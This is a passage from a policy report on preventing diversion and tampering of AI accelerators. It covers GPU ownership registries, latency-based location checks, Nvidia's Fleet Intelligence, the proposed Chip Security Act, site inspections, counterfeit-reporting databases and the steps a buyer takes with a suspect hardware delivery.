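Attestation would be far more useful against diversion if a buyer could look up the lawful owner of each key. No public registry appears to offer this lookup for GPUs, but companies have built narrower versions for server processors.

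Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, is a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). When a cloud provider installs a server, the server generates an identity number and the provider signs a statement claiming that number. Later attestation reports include the number, so a customer can match the reports to the provider.

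This system depends on the provider's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that if a dishonest operator removed a server from its data center, the server would still appear to belong there until the statement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

Google has a public registry that shows whether a processor belongs to Google, and Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has built this check into its own software. The check works only for Google's machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has a registry that covers several operators. According to zkVerify (2025), which belongs to the alliance, several members check and sign each entry, and no member can change the registry alone.

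All of these identify a processor's operator, but none records whether the processor was bought or exported lawfully. They would also lose track of GPUs moved to another server, and smugglers in Southeast Asia reportedly took machines apart and moved their GPUs this way.

In comments to BIS, the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended a registry of large groups of advanced chips in the United States, mainly so the government could track clusters capable of training powerful models. *OHGOOD* outlines an organisation that would record who owns AI chips.

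Suppose a broker offers a developer 40 H100s. With a registry based on device keys, the developer could run attestation on each GPU and check whether the broker was its recorded owner. If the registry listed the broker as the owner of 36 and a Thai company that had reported no sale as the owner of the other four, the developer could refuse those four or ask for an explanation. The developer would also have a record of the inquiry if investigators later asked what it knew, which matters under General Prohibition 10.

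A registry would do less to prevent the first step in most smuggling cases. OBON would have appeared as the registered owner of its servers, because Supermicro approved the sales. The entry would have helped only if someone tried to resell the GPUs to a buyer who checked the registry, and buyers in China had no reason to check it. Regular attestation from the registered owner's site could reveal missing machines sooner, but that requires evidence of location as well as identity.

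Companies would probably resist a public registry, since it would reveal the size of each developer's clusters to competitors and spies. The registry could instead return only a yes or no when a buyer submits a device ID and the seller's name. It would also need rules for lenders that repossess GPUs, for repairs, and for the millions of chips already in use, whose past sales nobody recorded in one place.

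Nvidia could start such a service with its own sales data. It knows which direct customer received each GPU, so it could at least tell a buyer when a GPU sold as new had first shipped to a company that is not on the seller's invoices. The answers would stay accurate after that first sale only if every distributor and server maker also reported its sales.

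## Verifying where chips are after installation

A GPU can prove its identity from any country with an internet connection, so an owner or regulator needs separate evidence of its location. They can measure how quickly the chip responds to a message, or send someone to inspect it. Remote checks can run every day if the operator leaves them switched on. An inspector can examine the machines directly, but sees them only on the day of the visit.

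### Measuring distance by delay

A delay-based location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the maker's certificate.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

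Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip can be no further away than:

5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign.

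Because no reply can travel faster than light, a short delay can show that a chip is near the server, but a long delay doesn't show that it is far away, since anyone can hold a reply back. A chip in the same building could delay its reply by 50 ms and produce the same result as a chip 5,000 km away. A slow reply therefore means only that the check failed, which could be due to smuggling or a congested network.

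To show that a chip is not in China, the operator has to show that it is closer to a server than any part of China is. The table gives approximate straight-line distances from three cities.

| Server in | Nearest part of China | Reply needed to rule China out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, 1,970 km | 19 ms or less |
| Bangkok | Yunnan, 830 km | 8 ms or less |
| Taipei | Fujian, 180 km | 1.7 ms or less |

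The check is easy to pass in Singapore but hard in Taipei, where a GPU that took 5 ms to sign its response would fail even if it were in the room next to the server. The server could subtract the signing time, but if it subtracted 5 ms too much, the chip could be 500 km further away than the result implied.

Without the signature, a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer on behalf of a GPU in Shenzhen. Because the GPU must sign each answer, that computer has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which takes at least 26 ms. A timed check can therefore catch forwarding, which defeats ordinary attestation. The check would fail if someone extracted the GPU's private key, because the computer in Singapore could then sign with a copy.

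Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that people will be able to get around checks built into chips until research advances substantially. They are writing about governments determined to cheat, which have far more resources than most resellers.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a free monitoring service that tracks installed chips. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional way to find faults and save power, and released it for general use in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

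The customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service the GPUs' temperature, power use, errors, workload and software versions. It can't change the server's settings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation daily or on request. According to Nvidia, in May 2026 the service didn't run attestation on the older Hopper generation, even though the H100 supports it. That excluded the H100s and H200s that smugglers bought in several of the known cases.

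Nvidia has published little about how the service determines location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the service times messages between the customer's machines and Nvidia's servers, and that it is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* adds that the service can indicate which country a chip is in. It is unclear whether the service calculates a strict limit on the chip's distance from the servers or estimates its location from typical delays. If it makes an estimate, an operator could shift the result by adding delay.

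Some location information comes from the operator. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. Nvidia's *Usage*, the agent's manual, explains that the operator can supply the zone's name when enrolling a machine. Anyone relying on a report should ask whether each location was measured or typed in.

The service keeps data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Customers can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody has edited it since, but the service would also sign a report containing a false zone name.

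The operator can disconnect a machine with a single command, so auditors should look most closely at machines that stop reporting. These may be broken, retired or diverted to China. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe an optional setting that removes machines from the dashboard after a period offline. Removed machines still appear in inventory reports, so an auditor should ask for those reports rather than rely on the dashboard. The notes also mention an early fault that gave GB200 GPUs duplicate serial numbers, which an auditor could have mistaken for fraud.

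#### Who sees the data

A cloud provider and its tenant can both receive alerts about the machines the tenant rents. Each sees only its own notification rules, but both can see the rules that mute alerts.

Reports differ on what Nvidia sees. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see whether its chips appear in a forbidden region. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia runs the service that collects the data, so its access probably depends more on its agreements with customers than on technical barriers. BIS would see the data when it audits a customer, but there is no public sign that it has direct access.

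### Nvidia's November 2026 measures

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia now required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so these companies have a strong reason to enrol. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers.

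On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. In the announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia said customers could use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

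CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes Nvidia's requirement as covering only some overseas neoclouds. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how it would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, but Megaspeed alone had imported more than that. Coverage so far is also a poor guide to how well the tool would detect smuggling, because most customers using it presumably chose to enroll, and a smuggler would have declined.

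The new requirement fixes part of this problem, but it doesn't cover a front company that isn't a neocloud and never installs the servers. Bloomberg recently found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data center, and their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A smuggler would be unlikely to enrol such servers from Shanghai, and Nvidia would notice they were missing from the service only if it compared enrolled machines with Gigabyte's shipping records.

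Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is renting it. Nvidia has addressed this by applying the US remote-access rule worldwide and, according to Tom's Hardware, by telling cloud providers to provide at least 51% of their computing services to customers outside China.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks on exported chips. By early November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put it in the final bill. Eastland reports that the Act changed very little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text and both chambers still had to vote on it, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for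 half a century.

#### Mechanisms, deadlines and reports

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted the chip to a country of concern (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

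Commerce would choose from several mechanisms, and one would be enough. The table lists the main options, based on Rehman and on Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting.

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Location ping | The GPU signals its location when it comes online | Needs a network connection and an uncopied key |
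| On-site audit or inventory | Someone visits the approved site | The operator can prepare if it knows the date |
| Company attestation | The company states where its chips are | Depends on the company's honesty |

"Attestation" here means a company's own statement, not a cryptographic check. Commerce would struggle to argue that a statement alone allowed reliable verification, because smugglers have easily forged end-user certificates.

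The House committee's version allows much more time than the one introduced in May 2025.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Set up reporting to BIS | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
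| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

These are maximums, and Commerce could move faster. Rehman argues that it should, because AI may advance a long way before 2030.

The reporting duty covers more than known smuggling. The responsible company would have to tell BIS whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, once the company had had reasonable time to check or repair it. It would also have to report attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism. If a million exported chips were sending daily pings and 1% failed, there would be 10,000 cases to resolve, mostly ordinary breakdowns. Commerce will need to set the repair period carefully, since a short one would swamp BIS with false alarms and a long one would give smugglers time to move the hardware.

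Commerce could also record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be mandatory. The record could supply much of the ownership information that attestation lacks.

#### Arguments for and against

The sponsors argue that existing controls have let too many chips reach China. They cite a House committee's conclusion that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The smuggling cases support their argument, because sellers relied on customers' paperwork and a few visits. An automatic check could reveal missing servers within days without a site visit.

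The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says the reaction from Nvidia's staff in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledges that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

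Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would not settle whether location checks are feasible. But less than three weeks after it appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require such checks of its own customers, which makes it hard to argue that they are infeasible. It is fairer to call them "untested", since nobody appears to have published a test of whether Fleet Intelligence can detect an operator who is trying to deceive it. That criticism applies mainly to pings, because companies and governments have carried out inspections for decades.

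Critics also worry about security. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown, since a thief who stole the shutdown command could halt a training run, but a weaker one against location checks, which don't require any control over the chip. Location checks do require extra software with an outside connection on each server, though customers can at least examine the published code of Nvidia's agent.

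Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a valid licence before they could connect. A fault in the licensing system or an attack on it could then disable lawful machines.

Verifying location raises privacy concerns, as attestation does. IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a cryptographic proof that a machine is inside an approved zone, without revealing its coordinates. A regulator could learn that a GPU was in Malaysia without learning which building it was in.

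Finally, tracking could cost US companies sales. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia already tells investors to expect no revenue from China, so the larger risk may be losing buyers elsewhere who don't want an American company or agency monitoring their data centers. There appears to be no public estimate of these losses. But tracking might also win some sales if it made BIS more willing to license exports to customers who could show where their chips were.

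### Inspecting the site

An inspector can check things that software can't, such as whether a building has enough power or servers are still in their boxes. The result depends on who inspects, when they come and what they count.

#### Who inspects

BIS has the most authority but few staff. It can attach conditions to export approvals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approvals depended on security and reporting requirements, which BIS would monitor. An earlier BIS program for pre-approved data centers could require the host government to allow on-site reviews, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*.

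Nvidia and the server makers know which machines they shipped and can refuse to sell more to a customer who turns inspectors away, but they profit from those sales. An independent auditor has less of a conflict of interest, as long as the operator doesn't choose the auditor.

#### When they come

The House version of the Chip Security Act mentions "periodic" audits, which Rehman considers too weak. An operator who knows the date of an audit can move hardware or bring in dummy servers, as smugglers allegedly did in the Supermicro case. Rehman recommends adding random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, to the scheduled ones.

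If an inspector comes once a year, a cluster could be missing for almost 12 months before anyone notices, whereas the alleged Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 took about three weeks. Monthly visits to every site would be expensive. It would be more practical to combine daily remote checks with one or two unannounced visits a year, plus an extra visit whenever a large group of machines stops responding without a good explanation.

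#### What they count

Each device has to prove its identity by signing a challenge from the inspector, because an inspector who only counts boxes could be fooled by fake labels or realistic dummy servers. The inspector should use their own computer for this and disconnect the selected racks from outside networks first, so that GPUs elsewhere can't answer.

The inspector also needs a list of the chips that should be there, because even a perfect count of installed GPUs can't reveal the ones that were never installed. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's deployed GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware, but Megaspeed had reportedly imported far more GPUs than Nvidia found.

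For the same reason, an inspector should pick the sample from the purchase records and then ask to see those GPUs, since a sample picked from the racks can't include a missing one. If 37% of a company's GPUs were absent, as in Megaspeed's case, a random sample of ten from its import records would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A GPU might be absent for an innocent reason, such as being in storage, but the inspector could then go to the warehouse and test it.

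Inspectors should also talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues list interviews and whistleblower programs among the ways to verify AI agreements, and note that these need no new technology. A technician who helped remove 500 servers would know, even if the records showed nothing missing. These methods work less well if only a few loyal employees were involved.

### What to ask for as a buyer or tenant

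Neither the Chip Security Act, which covers exported chips, nor Nvidia's new policy would impose a duty on a developer with its own data center in the United States. The developer could still use Fleet Intelligence to notice stolen or swapped GPUs. The most secure sites may not allow the outside connection the service needs. The agent can write its data to files instead, but the developer would then have to visit to confirm the GPUs' location.

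A developer that owns servers abroad should prepare for a Commerce requirement by the end of 2027. Before ordering, it should ask the supplier which checks the chips support and who will report failures. It should also update the device IDs in its asset register after every repair or move, so it can quickly explain a failed check.

A tenant can check the GPUs it rents, since Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants too. But those GPUs are obviously installed and working. If the provider has diverted hardware, it will be among the machines that the tenant never sees, and the tenant could still suffer if the authorities seized the provider's servers or cut off its supply. A developer should therefore ask a neocloud for:

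- **Enrolment.** Every GPU at the site reports to Fleet Intelligence or an equivalent, with tenant access to the data for the developer's own machines.
- **A signed monthly inventory.** It lists the device IDs of the rented GPUs and shows which locations the service measured.
- **Explanations for silence.** The provider accounts for any rented GPU that has been offline for more than, say, seven days.
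- **A site-wide comparison.** An independent auditor compares the provider's purchases with its installed GPUs, and tells the developer only whether they match. This protects other tenants' privacy.
- **Short-notice visits.** The developer or its auditor can come with a day's notice and choose which machines to test.
- **Prompt warning.** The provider tells the developer within a few days if it fails an inspection, loses its Nvidia partner status or has to report missing chips to BIS.
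- **Limits on data use.** The contract names who can see the developer's location and workload data, and for how long.

A small tenant may not get all of this and should prioritize the site-wide comparison, the only item on the list that covers hardware missing from the rest of the provider's fleet. The provider can also reuse one audit for all its tenants, and may need much of the same evidence for Nvidia or BIS anyway.

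## What commercial buyers cannot detect, and what to do with suspect hardware

A buyer that runs every available check could still receive a GPU with a malicious circuit added at the foundry, or sign a contract with a company that investigators already suspect. Chip makers, governments and a few large cloud companies hold most of the information that would reveal these problems. When a check raises a doubt, the buyer has to deal with hardware that may be worth millions of dollars and that it may not be allowed to use, store or return.

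### Who holds the missing resources

| Resource | Who holds it | Can a commercial buyer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | The chip designer and, in part, its foundry | Almost never |
| Known-good samples | The maker, and anyone who bought directly from it | Yes |
| Laboratories that can image advanced packages | Chip makers, some governments and universities, a few specialist firms | X-rays, yes; full circuit images of a GPU, not in practice |
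| Serial number and sales records | Chip makers, server makers and distributors, each for its own sales | Sometimes, if the company agrees to answer |
| Intelligence on front companies | BIS, police and intelligence agencies | Only the names that governments publish |
| Trained staff | Mainly the largest cloud companies, chip makers and defense contractors | Yes, but qualified people are scarce |
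| Right to inspect leased hardware | The provider that owns it | Only if the contract grants it |

Known-good samples are the easiest to get. A developer could buy one eight-GPU server directly from its maker for about $266,000, the price used earlier, and compare later deliveries with it. This comparison would not reveal a change made to every unit at the factory, because the sample would have it too.

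Design files are the hardest to obtain because they are among a chip designer's most valuable secrets. A buyer with a suspect chip could ask the designer to compare it with the design files. But the designer has a commercial reason not to find a fault in its own supply chain, so the buyer should also ask for an independent observer.

Some detection is possible only at the foundry. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) outlines an IBM method that uses data from the manufacturing process to detect malicious changes without destroying the chip. A buyer doesn't have these data and can't collect them from a finished GPU.

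Government intelligence would help most against diversion. Other companies had no official way to learn of the early tip about English's company or the US inspection of Megaspeed.

### Three buyers compared

Google is a well-documented example of a large buyer with its own tools. It designed a security chip called Titan for its servers and keeps a manufacturing record of each chip's public key. According to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, when a server joins Google's production network, Google's systems check the Titan's key against these records. A substitute Titan would fail this check even if its label were perfect. But the check covers only the Titan, so it would not detect a counterfeit GPU in the same server.

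Google and Microsoft also help develop Caliptra, the open-source security design, according to CHIPS Alliance, so they can influence what future chips can prove. Even so, engineers from the two companies told a NIST workshop in January 2026 that cloud providers must verify their hardware and "can't do it alone". The workshop's focus on cooperation may have encouraged them to say so, but few buyers have more expertise.

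A frontier developer that rents its GPUs may employ excellent security engineers, but it can't send them to open a server unless its contract allows this. A small neocloud can open any server it owns, but may employ nobody who would recognise an altered board.

There appears to be no public survey of how neoclouds check their hardware. The closest evidence is a talk by Serge Leef of Microsoft at an earlier NIST workshop, which Rekhi and colleagues summarise. Leef said the largest organisations have big teams of hardware security experts, while mid-size chip and system companies understand the need but lack the expertise and see no economic value in changing. He said system integrators rush products to market and fix security problems later. This was one speaker's view of the market, and it didn't mention neoclouds.

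The table compares the three buyers. Some entries are inferences, since nobody has published a test of what each can detect.

| | Hyperscaler | Developer renting capacity | Small neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Full | None without a contract term | Full |
| Hardware for comparison | A large fleet | Usually none | A few servers |
| Help from the chip maker | Likely, as a major customer | Usually through the provider | Depends on its partner status |
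| Hardware security staff | Specialist teams | Few | Few or none |
| What it is most likely to miss | Altered circuits | Physical changes, and diversion elsewhere in the provider's fleet | Altered firmware or circuits |

A developer and a small neocloud could each supply some of what the other lacks. The developer could send a specialist to the delivery inspection, and the neocloud could provide the access.

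### What surveys and audits show

Most of the evidence on buyers' practices is old or indirect. In 2020 GAO reviewed how 23 civilian agencies managed supply chain risks in information technology. None had fully adopted all seven basic practices GAO looked for, and 14 had adopted none. One of the seven was a procedure for detecting counterfeit or compromised products before installing them.

Defense suppliers seem to have done better, perhaps because their contracts required it. Defense Department data in GAO's 2016 study suggested that about 80% of the suppliers reviewed had a process for tracing parts, and about 70% had one for reporting and quarantining suspected counterfeits. The figures don't measure how well these processes worked.

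Private companies often want better hardware security than they have. *Guarding the Cloud* (Hertz, 2022) cites a survey of 1,406 IT and security staff in which 85% called hardware and firmware security a high priority, but only 64% said their organisations were working to improve it. Intel, which sells hardware security features, sponsored the survey.

Most recently, in 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation found that frontier labs and data center operators either treat AI data centers like ordinary ones or improvise their own controls.

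Skilled staff are also in short supply. Regan (2026) reports in *Strengthening ICT Supply Chains* that US data center employment grew by more than 60% between 2016 and 2023, to about 501,000. More than half of operators struggle to attract and keep qualified people, and assessing suppliers is among the skills they lack.

Spending more on supply chain security is difficult to justify. Rekhi and colleagues describe how the companies at NIST's first workshop on the subject, in 2024, struggled to show their managers a return on it. Leef compared selling security to selling vitamins, which is much harder than selling heart medicine. A developer that has never found a tampered GPU can't easily tell whether its checks are working, unnecessary or too weak.

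### Sharing reports of suspect parts

A buyer can partly make up for weak detection by learning what others have found. The two main databases of such findings are GIDEP, which the US government runs, and ERAI's, which is private.

#### GIDEP and ERAI

GIDEP collects reports of counterfeit and defective parts, test results, and notices about discontinued products. It is free to use, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government–Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP)*. The Defense Department's current rules, DoD (2022), limit membership to US and Canadian government bodies and businesses that supply them directly or indirectly. A developer that sells model access to a US agency could probably join, and the neocloud that rents it the servers might be able to as well. A French developer with no government customers in North America could not join.

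A member who finds a suspect part drafts a report with test results and photographs. Any manufacturer or supplier named in it normally gets at least 15 working days to respond, and GIDEP then publishes the report and the response together. GIDEP doesn't check whether the report is right. Members can upload a list of part numbers and have the database search for them automatically.

Members can't share the reports freely. Suppose a developer found a warning about a power supply used by its neocloud. If the neocloud wasn't a member, the developer would need permission from the report's author before passing it on.

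ERAI accepts purely commercial companies, so it is the more realistic choice for a developer without government business. Members pay for access. To join, suppliers must have traded for at least a year, work from a physical address and give ten trade references.

Both databases concentrate on fake and defective parts. A smuggled GPU that works perfectly doesn't fit well in either.

#### Why companies don't report

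In 2011 a Senate committee found about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in the defense supply chain. Companies had apparently not reported most of them to the Defense Department or criminal authorities, according to the Defense Standardization Program Journal. Many defense contractors later had to report such cases to GIDEP, and a 2019 rule from the Department of Defense and other agencies extended the requirement to other federal contracts.

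The contractors GAO interviewed said they held back because a supplier might sue them if the part turned out to be genuine. A 2012 law protects contractors that make a reasonable effort to check, but those interviewed disagreed about whether the protection was enough.

They also had no common standard of evidence for reporting. One contractor filed a report at the first sign of a counterfeit. A Navy center scored each part on several tests and reported it once the score passed a threshold, usually within a month. The Defense Logistics Agency waited to report until a criminal investigation confirmed the counterfeit, which could take five to seven years.

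Government findings often failed to reach the companies that needed them. GAO found 268 reports labelled "suspect counterfeit" in a separate Navy-run system, but only 10 had clearly reached GIDEP. Agencies also let only government readers see 29 of the 43 reports they submitted to GIDEP, even though companies made 96% of all downloads of suspect counterfeit reports.

The 2022 rules address some of these problems by creating a committee to monitor reporting and directing agencies that restrict a report to release a summary and review the restriction regularly. There appears to be no public count showing whether companies now report more.

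ERAI and agency officials said ERAI received far more reports than GIDEP largely because companies could report anonymously. GIDEP briefly allowed reports that didn't name a supplier, but this was less helpful because some contractors found those reports hard to act on. A better system would hide who filed the report but still name the seller.

#### Nothing comparable for AI accelerators

No public or industry database seems to list suspect AI accelerators. The nearest equivalent is AGMA Global, an alliance of technology manufacturers, distributors and government agencies that discusses counterfeits and unauthorised sales. AGMA Global's *Membership* presents the alliance mainly as a way to protect brands and profits, so it may help sellers more than buyers.

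AI developers have further reasons not to report suspect hardware. A report could reveal how many GPUs a developer has or damage its relationship with a supplier it can't replace. It could even amount to an admission that the developer had been running smuggled hardware.

Space contractors worked with GIDEP to set up a private system for early warnings based on limited information, because a bad part is especially dangerous in a spacecraft. AI developers and cloud companies could build a similar system to record device IDs, sellers and suspected faults. Antitrust lawyers would need to check the rules first, since the members would be competitors discussing their suppliers.

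### Handling a suspect delivery

Suppose a developer pays a distributor $1.33 million for five H100 servers and sends the 40 GPUs' device IDs to Nvidia. Nvidia replies that six of them first shipped two years ago to a company in Thailand that isn't on the distributor's invoices. The six GPUs may be used, smuggled or lawfully resold with a missing invoice. Until the developer finds out, it should treat all five servers as suspect and take these steps:

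1. Quarantine the servers. Disconnect them from every network, including the one for remote management, and lock them away from other stock. If a server is already running and may contain altered firmware, ask a forensic specialist before switching it off, because the contents of its memory will disappear.
2. Preserve the records. Photograph the crates, seals, labels and boards. Save the invoices, emails, camera footage, firmware and attestation results, and stop any automatic deletion. Log everyone who handles the hardware.
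3. Contact the maker, using details from its own website. Ask for a written answer about each GPU's model, first shipment and warranty, and whether anyone has reported it stolen.
4. Take legal advice before using, moving or returning anything. A lawyer should also word the notice to the distributor. Too little detail could weaken the developer's claim, while too much could help a dishonest seller prepare its story.
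5. Report the hardware to the right authority, which depends on the suspected fault.
6. Trace sister lots. Search the asset register for other hardware from the same seller, order or production batch, including machines already in service.

The developer should tell the lawyer on the first day, because under General Prohibition 10 even keeping smuggled servers in quarantine could require permission from BIS. It should also search for sister lots without waiting for the other steps, because machines from those lots may be handling model weights.

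Federal contractors may be required to report suspected counterfeits. Under the standard clause, a contractor must notify its contracting officer within 60 days of suspecting a counterfeit, as SamSearch's *FAR 52.246-26 Reporting Nonconforming Items* explains. Defense contracting officers have used new quality rules since February 2026 under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026), so contractors should check their own contracts. Companies without federal business can use the channels in NEMA's *Links to Report Counterfeit or Non-Compliant Products*, which include the US customs service's online allegation system.

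| Suspected fault | Where to report it | Keep using it? | Send it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, or used goods sold as new | The maker, customs, and GIDEP or ERAI for members | Not before testing | Only after securing the evidence |
| Tampering | The maker and the FBI | No | No, unless investigators agree |
| Diversion | BIS, through a lawyer | No, unless BIS permits it | No, unless BIS permits it |

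Staff need to learn this procedure before they have to use it. One model is a US law on counterfeit parts, which requires NASA to train everyone who buys, handles or installs electronic parts, and to keep an internal database of suspect sellers and parts, including their batch codes. A developer could record the same information in its asset register.

#### Returning the goods or keeping the evidence

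Suppliers often want the goods back before they give a refund. If the developer returns them, it loses its best evidence, and a dishonest distributor can resell the servers. If the servers are smuggled, sending them back could breach General Prohibition 10.

The developer can't simply keep everything, though. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a buyer who rejects goods must do so within a reasonable time and then hold them for the seller to collect. The code also lets either side inspect and test disputed goods to preserve evidence, and both sides can agree to an independent inspection. The developer could therefore propose that a neutral laboratory hold the servers, that both sides attend the tests, and that the refund depend on the result. A federal contractor should first check whether its contract requires it to keep suspect parts.

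Buyers can settle this more easily in the purchase contract. A clause could let the buyer hold suspect hardware for 60 days without losing its right to a refund. Leaving 40 GPUs idle for that long would cost about $144,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or 11% of their price. The contract could make the supplier cover that cost if the suspicion proved correct.

If the developer does have to return the servers, it should first copy the firmware and X-ray a few modules. It should also try to keep at least one of the six suspect GPUs.

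#### The risk of continued use

Under GIDEP's rules, members should use "sensible technical judgment" before continuing to use a part named in a report. For a cooling fan with a suspect label, careful monitoring may be enough. A suspect AI server is riskier because it might return wrong results without failing or give an attacker access to model weights.

Continued use also weakens the developer's legal position. A court could treat it as acceptance of the goods, which would end the right to reject them. It could also show that the developer kept using smuggled hardware after learning where it came from. BIS's May 2026 leniency towards good-faith operators may not cover a newly discovered problem.

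Operators of large clusters can usually take a few servers out of service, since they already have to replace failed ones during training. The developer could remove the suspect machines, go back to a copy of the model saved before those machines joined the run, and repeat some of the later calculations on trusted servers. If the results differed, the developer would have to decide how much of the training to redo.

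### Proposals for shared detection

Companies at NIST's January 2026 workshop broadly agreed that none of them could solve traceability alone. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that the companies were willing to agree on common terms and data formats, but they were reluctant to reveal proprietary data, and few wanted to replace their own systems with a universal one. They did not clearly agree on who should pay, though customers probably will in the end.

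A group of large cloud and chip companies at the workshop aimed to agree within six months on the minimum data needed to trace a chip, and then run a trial. No agreed list of that data appears to be public yet. NIST planned to start a prototype in mid-2026 and will probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

The four proposals below would each fill a different gap. Their costs are illustrative and based on assumed figures, because there seem to be no published estimates for AI hardware.

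#### A duty to confirm serial numbers

Lawmakers or large customers could require chip makers to tell a buyer what model a serial number belongs to, when the unit first shipped, and whether the named seller is in the maker's records. If each automated answer cost 10 cents, and 1% also needed an hour of staff time at $100, checking 10,000 GPUs would cost about $11,000, compared with around $330 million for the GPUs themselves.

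Chip makers could object that the answers would expose their customers, and that forgers could use the service to find valid numbers. To protect customers, the maker could answer only yes or no about the seller, as with an ownership registry, though the service would miss unreported resales. Requiring the GPU to sign the request with its own key would stop forgers from searching for valid numbers. This service is probably the best proposal to start with, because the data already exist and it would help against both used GPUs sold as new and some diverted ones.

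#### A shared testing laboratory

Several buyers could share a laboratory that none of them could justify alone. If it cost $20 million a year, ten large buyers would each pay $2 million, or about 0.6% of the price of 10,000 GPUs. At the imaging speed in Puschner and colleagues' experiment, ten microscopes would need about four months to photograph one H100 processor, so the laboratory could investigate a chip that already looked suspicious but couldn't screen deliveries.

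It would also need design files or trustworthy samples, and members might not want competitors to know which supplier had sold them a bad part. If it found nothing for a few years, members might stop paying. Buyers could start more cheaply by sharing the results of tests they already run.

#### Access to government screening

BIS could let sellers and large buyers submit a company's name before a transaction to learn whether there is a reason to wait. This would help more against front companies than the other three proposals. If BIS received 2,000 requests a year and each took one employee a working day, it would need about nine more staff, almost as many as the officers it had abroad in 2025.

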